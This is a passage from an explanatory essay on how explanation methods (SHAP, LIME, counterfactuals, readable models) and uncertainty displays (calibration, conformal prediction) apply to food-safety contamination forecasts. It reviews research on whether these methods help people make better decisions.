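They conclude that the proof of uniqueness is "meaningless" in practice, since each way of filling in missing values produces its own set of Shapley values. Chen and colleagues reply that any method must divide credit among correlated inputs, and that the two versions suit different purposes. The marginal version describes how the model's formula uses each input, while the conditional version describes what information the forecast reflects, directly or indirectly.

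The difference between the methods matters when an officer is deciding whether to override a forecast. The officer in the earlier example needed to know whether a forecast of 8% already included last night's drain repair. If the model does not use maintenance records, the marginal method gives the repair zero. The conditional method, if the program has the records, may give it a positive share, because repairs raise the humidity. That share is a useful sign that her evidence overlaps with the model's, though it does not show by how much, and she could mistake it for proof that the model uses the records. A zero is not conclusive either, since an input that the model does use can get zero when its value matches the baseline. A list of the model's inputs would answer her question better than either chart.

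### A simple model around one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how the method learns a readable model around a single forecast. The program makes many altered copies of the batch's data, runs the original model on each, and fits a short linear equation to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Copies of a text have words missing, and copies of a photograph have patches blurred into their surroundings.

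For a batch of chicken, the manager might see "each extra degree of storage temperature adds 2 points". Like a SHAP chart, this gives her something to check, and it seems to tell her something more practical: what a small change would do to the forecast. Whether it really does depends on how far the neighbourhood extends. Here are two invented models that use only temperature:

| Storage temperature | Forecast, model A | Forecast, model B |
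|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2% | 2% |
| 5°C | 6% | 10% |
| 6°C | 8% | 8% |
| 7°C | 10% | 6% |

Model B has a bump at 5°C, which could easily happen in a flexible model if its training data included few warm batches. Suppose the batch was at 6°C. A straight line through model B's forecasts for 5, 6 and 7°C falls by 2 points per degree, while a line fitted to all four forecasts, with equal weights, rises by 1 point per degree. The manager would therefore read that warmth lowers the forecast or raises it, depending on which forecasts were used to fit the line.

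Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, and they prove that with a particular weighting, the same fitting procedure computes Shapley values. Unlike LIME's usual weights, this weighting guarantees that the resulting numbers add up to the forecast, though that guarantee is less helpful than it sounds.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Both models forecast 8% for the batch at 6°C, which is 6 points above their forecast for a baseline batch at 2°C. Temperature is the only input, so SHAP attributes all 6 points to it in both models. If the manager asks what the forecast would have been with the store one degree colder, the answer is 6% for model A and 10% for model B. She can't tell from the SHAP value which model she has, because it is 6 points for both.

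Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete (the shares sum to the gap from the baseline) and linear (the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each). SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. For example, a rule for reading SHAP values might be that a positive share for temperature means a colder store would lower the forecast. In the worst case, such a rule is as likely to indicate a lower forecast when the forecast would not fall as when it would.

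The theorem shows that a rich class contains models on which the rule fails, not that SHAP misleads on every model a food plant would fit. If the developer has forced the forecast to rise with temperature everywhere, model B is impossible and the manager's rule works for a question about cooling. The theorem also does not apply to linear models. With the marginal method, an input's share in a linear model is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so anyone who knows those two values can recover the weight from the share. For very small changes, software can often compute the model's slope at the batch directly.

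Despite the theorem, the manager can still find out what the model would forecast at 5°C by entering 5°C and running it again. A display with a slider for each input would give the exact answer with very little computation, which is a good reason not to infer it from a bar chart. LIME falls outside the theorem because its numbers need not sum to the forecast, but the example of model B shows that this is not a reason to prefer it.

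### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the recommended action. To find that change, a program takes the batch, the model, the threshold, and a measure of how big a change is, then searches for the closest version of the batch whose forecast falls on the other side of the threshold.

The batch has a forecast of 8%, and the threshold is 4%. With negative swabs and the same warm storage, the forecast would be 4%, which still means holding the batch. With ordinary storage and the same swab results, it would be 3%. The program might try temperatures in between and report, "At 3°C instead of 6°C, the model would have recommended release." This explains why the model recommended holding the batch rather than releasing it. The results also help the manager decide what to check. The recommendation depends on the temperature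 reading, which matters if she distrusts the thermometer. If she distrusts only the swabs, she can check them later, because changing their results alone would not change the recommendation.

A store at 4°C together with one positive swab instead of two might also bring the forecast below 4%. Whether that is a smaller change than three degrees depends on how many degrees a swab is worth, which someone has to decide when setting up the program. A manager who sees only one counterfactual may think it is the only way the recommendation could have been different.

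Anyone can check a counterfactual by feeding the altered batch data to the model, whereas a LIME equation may misrepresent the model. But people can mistake a counterfactual for advice. Chilling the chicken to 3°C now would change the next temperature reading without removing any Listeria.

### Causes and remedies

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (Arrighi, Zullich and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a quality manager could use feature attributions from a freshness model to decide whether corrective action should target the cooling chain or the way staff handle the product. It also warns that storage time, packaging and humidity can be correlated with the outcome a model predicts without causing it. An attribution cannot show whether a feature is a cause or only a correlate. Suppose a plant's cold store tends to warm up on busy days, when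 crews also clean less thoroughly. A model may then use temperature as a sign of poor cleaning, and repairing the refrigeration would lower the model's contamination forecasts without reducing the contamination.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an input can receive a large attribution even when it has no connection with the outcome. Such an input, called a suppressor, helps the model by cancelling noise in another input. One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and age gets an attribution.

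A food plant could have the same problem with an optical sensor that picks up a glow from both bacteria and the meat itself. Suppose the model's score is the sensor reading minus the meat's glow, and that the reading averages 5 and the meat's glow averages 4, so the average score is 1. One batch has a reading of 9 and a meat glow of only 2, so its score is 7. By the rule for linear models, the reading gets 9 − 5 = 4 points and the meat's glow gets −1 × (2 − 4) = 2 points, which together account for the rise of 6. In this example, dim and bright meat are contaminated equally often, and the model uses the meat's glow only to correct the reading. But a manager who sees "dim meat: +2" would naturally conclude that dim meat is a warning sign.

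Haufe and colleagues argue that a method must not give importance to inputs unrelated to the outcome if people are to use it to find causes, choose remedies or check a model against expert knowledge. They object to an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a doctor decides whether to trust a forecast of flu after seeing that sneezing and headache counted towards it. A suppressor in such a list might look medically absurd and lead the doctor to reject a sound forecast.

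That criticism is fair, but it applies less to checking the inputs. If the measurement of the meat's glow is off by 2, the score is off by 2, so the manager has good reason to inspect that sensor. The attribution accurately describes what the model computed, but it is misleading if she takes it as a statement about chicken.

Counterfactuals have the same limit. Haufe and colleagues point out that a recommended change may involve a suppressor or a mere symptom, and so alter only the model's output. They cite Karimi and colleagues, who show that, in general, recommending changes that would work requires complete knowledge of the causes behind the data. To find a remedy, a plant therefore needs to investigate, for example by changing one practice on one of two lines and swabbing both for some weeks.

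### Similar past cases

An explanation can also consist of examples. The program measures how much each past batch with laboratory results differs from the present one, then shows the few most similar batches with their outcomes. People find this easy to follow, since experienced staff already compare new problems with old ones. It mainly helps the manager decide whether to accept a forecast, because it shows part of the model's record on similar batches, especially if the display includes the old forecasts.

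Someone again has to define which past batches count as "like this one". Suppose the present batch was at 6°C with two positive swabs. One past batch was at 6°C with no positive swabs, and another was at 3°C with two. If one positive swab counts as much as one degree, the first past batch is at a distance of 2 and the second at 3, so the first is nearer. Counting a swab as two degrees raises the first distance to 4 and makes the second batch nearer.

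Rare hazards create a worse problem. If batches like this one have an 8% chance of contamination, the chance that the five nearest are all clean is 0.92⁵, or 66%. So the manager will usually see five clean batches, which look like strong evidence against the forecast even though it is correct. Showing the nearest contaminated batch alongside the nearest clean one doesn't fix this, because it makes the two outcomes look equally common. It would be more informative to show how many of several hundred similar batches were contaminated than to show five individual batches.

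Similar cases may also have little to do with how the model reached its forecast. Some models do forecast by finding similar cases and averaging their outcomes. With a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, however, a second program finds the similar cases separately. They can still be valuable evidence, but the manager should not assume that the model looked up those batches to make its forecast.

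### Models that people can read

All the methods so far add an explanation to a model that is too complicated to follow. The alternative is to use a model that needs no added explanation, such as a scorecard. The earlier score sheet gives two points for a positive drain swab and one for a late cleaning. The plant could print the contamination rate of past batches beside each total: 0.5% for no points, 1% for one, 3% for two and 7% for three. The manager can then check the addition, see that drain repairs are not on the card, and work out how the forecast would change if a swab result were wrong. But the card leaves out detail, such as whether a cleaning was ten minutes or six hours late.

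An additive model keeps more detail. It has a separate curve for each input, which can bend wherever the data does, and adds the heights of the curves to get the forecast, usually in log-odds. The manager can look at the whole curve for temperature and see a bump like model B's before the model is used on any batch. A purely additive model cannot represent inputs that reinforce each other beyond this sum. In the SHAP example, warm storage about doubled the odds of contamination and positive swabs raised them by about half. An additive model with those two effects would give the batch about 6%, where the original model gave 8%. Developers can add a joint table for a pair of inputs, but the manager then has one more thing to read.

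The best-known success of additive models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Fewer of these patients had died because they had received more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers could see the asthma term and remove it, but the same pattern would have been much harder to find in a neural network trained on the same data. Being able to read the model was not enough, since someone also had to know enough medicine to see that the term was dangerous.

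A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given those whose arrows point to it. *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization* (Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2025) used one for French breadmaking, whose variables were 27 measurements from kneading to the finished loaf. An algorithm proposed the arrows from 287 observations, within limits that experts had set so that nothing measured in the oven could influence the kneading. When dough hydration is high, for example, the network gives slack dough a very high probability.

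Networks have two advantages for checking. The first is that they can make a forecast when an input is unknown. Suppose that condensation occurs on 20% of shifts, and that contamination affects 4% of batches with it and 0.5% of batches without it. If nobody has looked at the ceiling, the network forecasts 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.2%. If the manager reports condensation, the forecast rises to 4%. The second advantage is that networks can work backwards. If a laboratory finds a contaminated batch, the probability that there was condensation is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%, so investigators could start there. However, Twitchell and colleagues note that people tend to read the arrows as causes when they may only represent associations, and that a diagram with dozens of variables is hard to take in.

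### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that, wherever possible, people should use models they can understand instead of explaining black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some cases, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and would not need the model. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong.

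Lundberg and Lee largely agree with Rudin that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they argue that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets and so need explaining. Rudin replies that the gain in accuracy is often small or absent when the data come in well-chosen columns, such as age or the number of previous offences. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. She also argues that when very many different models fit a dataset about equally well, some of them are probably simple. She therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision where a readable model performs as well.

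The proposal is hard to object to in that form, and a food plant can test whether the condition holds by fitting both kinds of model and comparing them on batches that neither has seen. The choice is harder when the simpler model is slightly less accurate. Suppose the black box catches 90 of 100 contaminated batches and a scorecard catches 87, with the same number of false alarms. The scorecard is safer only if managers correct at least three more misses when they can follow the model than when they cannot. Comparing the two models alone cannot settle this, because it depends on how people behave.

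Rudin's position is harder to maintain for images and text. A scorecard of a million pixels would be useless, and a camera system for detecting foreign bodies on a conveyor belt probably needs a neural network. Arrighi and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a heat map, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the model, to see whether it responded to the contaminant or to a reflection on the packaging. This check is worthwhile but limited. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution methods for heart traces, notes that a highlighted wave might matter for its height, shape or timing, and that equally good models produced quite different maps. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps and favours networks that classify a new image by comparing parts of it with parts of stored examples. A person can at least look at the matching pairs, but may still not know which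 similarity the network used.

People also misread readable models. Haufe and colleagues show that even the best possible linear model gives weight to suppressors, and report that additive models have the same problem. In the meat example, the whole model was one subtraction, and "dim meat: +2" was still misleading. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model correctly without knowing how its inputs relate to one another and to the outcome. Black boxes have this problem and others besides. A plant that replaces SHAP with a scorecard no longer has to worry that the explanation misrepresents the model, but the mismatch between the model and the world remains.

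For forecasts from swabs, temperatures and cleaning times, Rudin's position seems the better default. The data is tabular, most plants have too little of it to support a very complex model, and the officer with the drain repair could see what the model leaves out.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can turn any of these results into sentences. It writes by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, given the text so far. How this affects an explanation depends on whether the language model also made the forecast.

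Suppose a separate model made the forecast, and the plant's software sends the language model the 8% and the two SHAP values. The language model might write, "The batch was stored too warm, which allowed Listeria from the contaminated line to multiply." The two inputs it mentions come from the forecast, but the explanation that bacteria multiplied comes from patterns in its training text, and the forecasting model may not have learned any such relationship. If the officer asks whether the forecast takes account of drain repairs and the software has not supplied a list of inputs, the language model can only produce a plausible-sounding answer.

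Twitchell and colleagues tried this arrangement with their bread network. An assistant based on GPT-4 received the results of the user's operations and explained them in a chat. Three modellers and one agricultural researcher gave feedback. Some found the assistant useful for keeping track of tests and summarising results, but they thought its answers were too long, and one participant noticed inconsistencies when it went deeper into what the variables meant. The quality of the answers also depended on whether the variables had English or French names. The study is a poor guide to what current systems can do, because only four people gave feedback and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

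A more lasting problem is that the assistant can treat an association as evidence of a cause, as it did in one answer. A test had found that the colour and thickness of bread were related even after taking crispness into account. The assistant explained this correctly, but added that changing the process to alter the colour might unintentionally alter the thickness. The test had not shown this. Colour and thickness might share a cause, or each might affect crispness, in which case taking crispness into account could itself create the relation. The researchers complained only of the answer's length. A reader might make the same mistake when looking at a bar chart, but here the assistant's fluent explanation included it.

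When the language model makes the forecast itself, the reasons it writes can influence the forecast only if it writes them first, because it computes the number from the text that comes before it. The number also depends on everything else in that text and on internal calculations that the model does not have to write down. The stated reasons may therefore differ from the computation, and nothing in the process compares the two or corrects the reasons.

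Such a rationale can still help the manager check a forecast if it names something she can inspect. For an override, the plant's software should copy the list of inputs and their dates directly from the model's settings and logs, without using the language model.

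## How a model can state its uncertainty and its limits

After the drain repair, the officer started from the model's 8% and multiplied the odds by five to get 30%. If 15 of every 100 batches with an 8% forecast turn out to be contaminated, her starting number was wrong and so is her 30%. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the event happens. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, define this for every probability a model can give, so the event should happen in 8% of all cases with an 8% forecast, for example.

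### Checking stated probabilities against results

To check calibration, a plant takes past batches that have laboratory results and played no part in fitting the model. It groups them by forecast and compares each group's average forecast with its contamination rate. Here are invented results for 10,000 batches:

| Forecast | Batches | Average forecast | Contaminated | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
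| Below 2% | 9,000 | 0.4% | 36 | 0.4% |
| 2% to 5% | 600 | 3% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 5% to 10% | 300 | 7% | 34 | 11.3% |
| Above 10% | 100 | 20% | 21 | 21% |

The model does well except in the third row, where its forecasts imply 21 contaminated batches and the laboratory found 34. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The developer can fit a correction to past results, so that a raw 7% appears on the manager's screen as 11%. Neural networks often need this correction because the program rescales their raw scores to lie between 0 and 1 without adjusting them to match observed frequencies.

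A calibrated model can still be useless. If 1% of a plant's batches are contaminated, a model that gives every batch a 1% chance of contamination is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't use it to decide which batch to hold.

Good calibration on average can also hide a serious failure. For example, a model might forecast an 8% risk of contamination for each of 1,000 batches of chicken, and 80 might turn out to be contaminated. Those 80 might be 32 of the 800 sliced batches (4%) and 48 of the 200 diced batches (24%). An officer who holds batches with a risk of 20% or more would release all the diced chicken because its forecast was 8%, although its actual contamination rate was above her threshold. A border inspectorate could make the same mistake with one exporting region.

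The remedy is to check each product or region separately, but this soon leaves too few cases in each group. Ten products on four lines in two seasons make 80 groups, so a plant with 100 contaminated batches a year has about one per group. Hullman and colleagues note that methods for calibrating a model within many overlapping groups at once often need an impractical amount of data. A plant probably has to choose a few groups in advance, such as each main product and any new machine, and show the number of cases beside each rate.

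### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, gives a set of possible answers instead of one, along with a guarantee of how often such sets include the true answer. The common version is split conformal prediction. Take a camera system that labels foreign bodies on a conveyor belt as bone, plastic or metal, with a target of 90%:

1. The developer sets aside 99 images with known labels that played no part in training.
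2. For each image, the program computes a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the object was bone and the model gave bone 0.9, the score is 0.1. High scores mark the images on which the model did badly.
3. The program sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounded up when it is not a whole number.
4. For a new image, the program scores every label as if it were the true one, and outputs each label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

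If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, a label is included in the set when its probability is at least 0.25. An image with probabilities of 0.60 for bone, 0.30 for plastic and 0.10 for metal gets the set "bone or plastic", while one with 0.95 for bone gets only "bone".

The guarantee requires that the new image resemble the held-out ones in a particular sense, called exchangeability: the 100 images could equally well have arrived in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the true label passes. In symbols, with α as the permitted error rate (here 10%):

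P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however poor the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets. *MRC-Net* tested a plant disease classifier whose best guess was right only 39% of the time on one collection of photographs. Its sets still included the right disease 91% of the time, with an average of 2.7 diseases per set. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with labels chosen by several experts, and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

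The guarantee is also an average over all sets, so it does not apply to any particular kind of set. Suppose the camera system handles 1,000 images and 900 of its sets include the true label. The true label might be in 510 of the 600 single-label sets (85%) and 390 of the 400 larger sets (97.5%). An inspector who expected 90% of the single labels to be right would trust them too much. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises several publications for relying on single-label sets in this way.

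A batch of chicken has only two possible labels, so its prediction set can be "clean", "contaminated", both or neither. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer patients, recommends treating a set with both labels as a sign that the measurements do not settle the question, and responding with closer monitoring or another test. That is sensible advice for a food plant too. But a manager with a threshold of 2% can compare it with a calibrated forecast of 8%, not with "clean or contaminated". As Hullman and colleagues point out, a set doesn't show which of its members is more credible. A probability is therefore more useful for deciding whether to hold or release a batch. Sets are better suited to questions with many possible answers, such as which of 40 suppliers an outbreak came from.

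### When the hazard is rare

If 1% of batches are contaminated, a program that always answers "clean" is right 99% of the time and meets a 90% target. Split conformal prediction can come close to doing this. A set of 99 held-out batches will probably include at most one contaminated batch, so the clean ones determine the cut-off. Their scores are tiny (a forecast of 0.4% gives a score of 0.004), so the cut-off might be 0.03. The prediction set then includes "contaminated" only when the forecast is at least 97%, which the chicken model may never produce. A contaminated batch with a forecast of 12% gets an empty set, because "clean" scores 0.12 and "contaminated" scores 0.88. If the software must display at least one label and picks the likelier, the manager will see "clean".

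The developer can avoid this by computing two cut-offs, one from contaminated batches only and one from clean batches only. On average, at least 90% of contaminated batches then get a set that includes "contaminated", and at least 90% of clean batches get one that includes "clean". But finding enough contaminated batches is difficult. With n of them, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If that position is greater than n, there is no such score, so the cut-off becomes infinite and every set includes "contaminated".

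| Target for contaminated batches | Fewest contaminated batches needed | Batches to test if 1% are contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | about 900 |
| 95% | 19 | about 1,900 |
| 99% | 99 | about 9,900 |

These batches must be separate from the training batches, and using only the minimum number gives poor results. With nine contaminated batches, the cut-off depends entirely on the lowest forecast among them. If that forecast was 0.3%, every later batch with a forecast of at least 0.3% gets the label "contaminated", which might be most of the plant's production. If all nine happened to be easy cases, the cut-off is too high. About one time in 20, a cut-off based on nine cases will cover fewer than 72% of future contaminated batches. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the cut-off depends on the tenth-lowest forecast, so one unusual batch affects it much less.

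Several plants could reach such numbers by pooling their data on contaminated batches, but Wiedmann and Jung told IFT that companies and facilities mostly keep their data to themselves and have few ways to share it. Pooling would also weaken the assumption behind the guarantee, since a batch from another company's plant may not resemble the next batch from this one.

### Batches unlike the past ones

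A calibration table and a conformal guarantee both describe batches like those in the records. Software can warn a manager when a new batch is different. The simplest check compares each input with its past range, and flags a humidity of 97% if the training data stopped at 93%. A better check also covers combinations of inputs, because a warm room and a dry ceiling may each be common but never have occurred together. The program measures the distance from the new batch to the most similar past batch, and warns if it is greater than, say, 99% of the distances between past batches and their own nearest neighbours. With that setting, about 1 in 100 ordinary batches will trigger a false warning.

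Such a warning means that the forecast has little support, not that the chicken is dangerous. The absence of a warning is weak reassurance, because the program compares only the inputs it records. If the plant replaces the slicer and no input records the slicer's model, the new batches will look like the old ones in the data. Wiedmann and Jung cite infrastructure failures and unusual patterns of traffic through a plant as events that historical data represents poorly. They advise companies to test a model on realistic failure scenarios as well as past cases.

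Prediction sets themselves give some warning by growing larger. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) distorted photographs with blur, frost and artificial snow, which the model had not seen in training. For hard images, the sets grew to an average of 30 labels in one group and 91 in another, out of 1,000 possible labels. But across different selections of distorted images, the sets tended to include the true label only about 80% of the time, short of the 95% target.

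Drift is a change that builds up or persists over time, and it can occur while every batch's inputs look normal. If a new supplier doubles the plant's contamination rate from 1% to 2% while the signs of contamination stay the same, the odds for each batch roughly double. A batch that the model puts at 8% then has a probability of about 15%. To notice the change, the plant has to compare forecasts with results month by month. If it makes 10,000 batches a year and tests all of them, it expects about 8 positives a month, so a rise to 17 would stand out at once. If it tests one batch in ten, it expects fewer than one positive a month before the change and fewer than two after it, so confirming the change could take months.

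Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of conformal prediction that handle drift. One gives more weight to the held-out cases that best represent present conditions. The other adjusts the cut-off whenever recent prediction sets have missed the true label too often. This second method requires learning the true label soon after each forecast, which never happens for most batches of food.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

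All these checks use batches or premises that someone tested, and often, as in the Hangzhou trial, the forecast decided whether anyone tested them.

The problem gets worse when inspection results become the next training data. Suppose bakeries and butchers both fail 5% of inspections in the long run. In the first year inspectors visit 40 of each, and by chance three bakeries and one butcher fail. The model learns rates of 7.5% and 2.5%, so the inspectorate sends all 80 of the next year's inspections to bakeries. Four fail. The bakeries' record is now 7 failures in 120 visits, or 5.8%, which is closer to the true rate but still above the butchers' 2.5%. Inspectors therefore visit only bakeries again in the third year, and the model gets no new data to correct its figure for butchers. Counting every unvisited shop as a pass would make the error worse by pushing the butchers' forecast towards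 zero.

People's judgement also distorts the record. If a manager tests unflagged batches only when something looks wrong, those batches will be contaminated more often than the other unflagged ones, and the model will seem to miss more than it does. If a flag leads the crew to clean the line, the next batch may be clean as a result, and the flag will look like a false alarm about the line. Extra care for patients with asthma distorted the pneumonia model's data in a similar way.

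The best remedy is to choose some items for testing at random, regardless of the forecast, and to record each item's chance of being selected. An item with a 1 in 50 chance then counts as 50 items when the plant estimates its contamination rate. But random tests are an expensive way to study rare misses. In the first chicken plant example, about 0.1% of unflagged batches were contaminated. If the plant tests 200 of these batches at random, it will probably find no contamination and can then conclude only that the rate is likely below 1.5%.

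Wiedmann and Jung recommend running a new model in parallel with the plant's existing programme so that staff can compare the two. As long as staff keep choosing tests the way they did before, the results can also provide evidence for or against the forecasts.

### Whether people make better decisions with this information

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran one of the earlier tests of displayed confidence. They asked 72 online workers to guess from eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 guesses and could switch to the model's answer after each one. Some were shown the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. As a designer would hope, they switched more often than the others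 when the model's confidence was above 80%.

The participants' final answers were no more accurate, however. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, and when it was not, the case was usually hard for them too. A confidence score can tell someone when to stop relying on the model, but it helps only if she has something better to use, as the officer who knows about the drain repair does. In the experiment, some participants knew the person's marital status when the model did not, but this made no significant difference.

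Newer studies of confidence scores have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the model's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that participants reading radiographs became less accurate when they saw a heat map, then recovered when the system added its diagnosis and percentage confidence. Because the diagnosis and percentage were added together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

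Prediction sets have better experimental support, at least in tests with lay people. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 450 people for three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. One third of the participants had no help, one third saw the model's three likeliest labels, and one third saw a conformal set. The three labels and the conformal sets included the right answer about equally often. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with three labels. People with conformal sets were not consistently faster.

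The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, so part of the benefit may have come from having fewer wrong labels to consider. The model's best guess alone correctly identified about 67% of the emotions, more than people did with any display. Where the model was weak, as with photographs of bandages and batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than people who had no help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) treats it as a distinct harm when an expert using such a system gets a case wrong that she would have got right alone, and finds that limiting this harm means giving up some accuracy.

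The results with distorted photographs were more mixed. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared four displays in a study of 599 people, who each labelled 16 images. On hard, distorted images, people with prediction sets were the most accurate. On easy, distorted images, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for people who saw only the model's best guess and its probability. On hard images without distortion, accuracy was 74% with small sets and 53% with large ones, although the images with large sets were probably harder.

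None of these experiments resembles a search for Listeria. Cresswell and colleagues used the same number of examples for each label, whereas a manager sees about 99 clean batches for each contaminated one. She also has to decide whether to act on a small probability, rather than which of ten labels fits best.

A model can also withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided on treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. For the conditions on which the model was likely to mislead them, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time before they had any AI, but only 50% of the time among those who saw its predictions. Other clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful predictions,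 which partly restored accuracy.

But those clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. This happened even though everyone had confirmed in advance that the message did not mean the patient was healthy. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, and a real system would have to guess. If food plant managers respond to a missing forecast as the clinicians did, they will release more contaminated batches. A plant would do better to set a default action for these cases, such as sending the batch for testing.

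Uncertainty displays can also change how people check a model's output. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on advice from language models, found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty for each stated relation between facts led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they used the marks as a substitute for checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast came with its uncertainty, and adding the model's past performance did not significantly change that. Lower confidence may be appropriate if the forecast is uncertain, but some users will probably dislike it.

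Showing people a model's best-calibrated probabilities may not be the best way to improve their own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, first alone, then with a model that was right 94% of the time, and then alone again. One group saw well-calibrated probabilities, which for such an accurate model are mostly close to 0 or 100%. Another saw the same model's original, less extreme probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. Afterwards, only the group that saw the less extreme probabilities was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.041 instead of 0.063 (0 is perfect). All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The novices were right only about 70% of the time, so probabilities close to 0 or 100% were a poor guide to how confident they should be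 in their own judgments.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) goes further and changes the number people see while making the decision. It adjusts a calibrated model's probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and losses, and reports better decisions as a result. The adjusted number could suit someone who reacts to it by feel, but it would mislead the officer who multiplies the odds by five and compares the answer with 20%, because her calculation needs the true probability. A plant could reasonably keep the calibrated figure for live decisions and use a more cautious one in training exercises, where no batch depends on it.

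## How the quality of an explanation is tested

Laboratory results can show whether a plant's forecast was right, but not whether "warm storage added 3.5 points" was a good explanation of it. Researchers test whether an explanation accurately describes what the model computed (faithfulness), whether people understand it, and whether they make better decisions with it. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

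A camera system that looks for bone fragments on a conveyor belt might give the inspector a heat map that neatly outlines a fragment. The inspector would find the map convincing, but simple software that traces the edges in a photograph would draw much the same outline without using the model. If the model had responded to a reflection beside the fragment, the outline would look no different, and the map would be plausible but unfaithful because it wouldn't show what the model responded to.

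An explanation can also be faithful but useless. Suppose the chicken model adds 5 points to the forecast for every batch from line 2, because that line had a bad year, and the officer reads "line 2: +5 points". This accurately describes what the model did. But all of today's batches came from line 2, so the explanation doesn't help her choose which to hold, and it gives her nothing to inspect.

### Does the explanation match the model?

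The most obvious test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the forecast changes. In the earlier example, warm storage and positive swabs together gave a forecast of 8%, and SHAP attributed 3.5 points to temperature and 2.5 to swabs. Removing temperature lowers the forecast by 5 points, to 3%, and removing the swabs lowers it by 4 points, to 4%. Temperature has the larger effect, as it does in the SHAP chart, so the chart passes this test.

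Removal tests can also reject a correct explanation. Suppose a store has two thermometers, and a model forecasts 8% if either reads above 5°C and 2% otherwise. Both read 6°C. Replacing one reading with a normal 3°C doesn't change the forecast, because the other is still high, but replacing both lowers it by 6 points. SHAP would give each thermometer 3 points, which is fair, but a test that removes one input at a time would reject this explanation.

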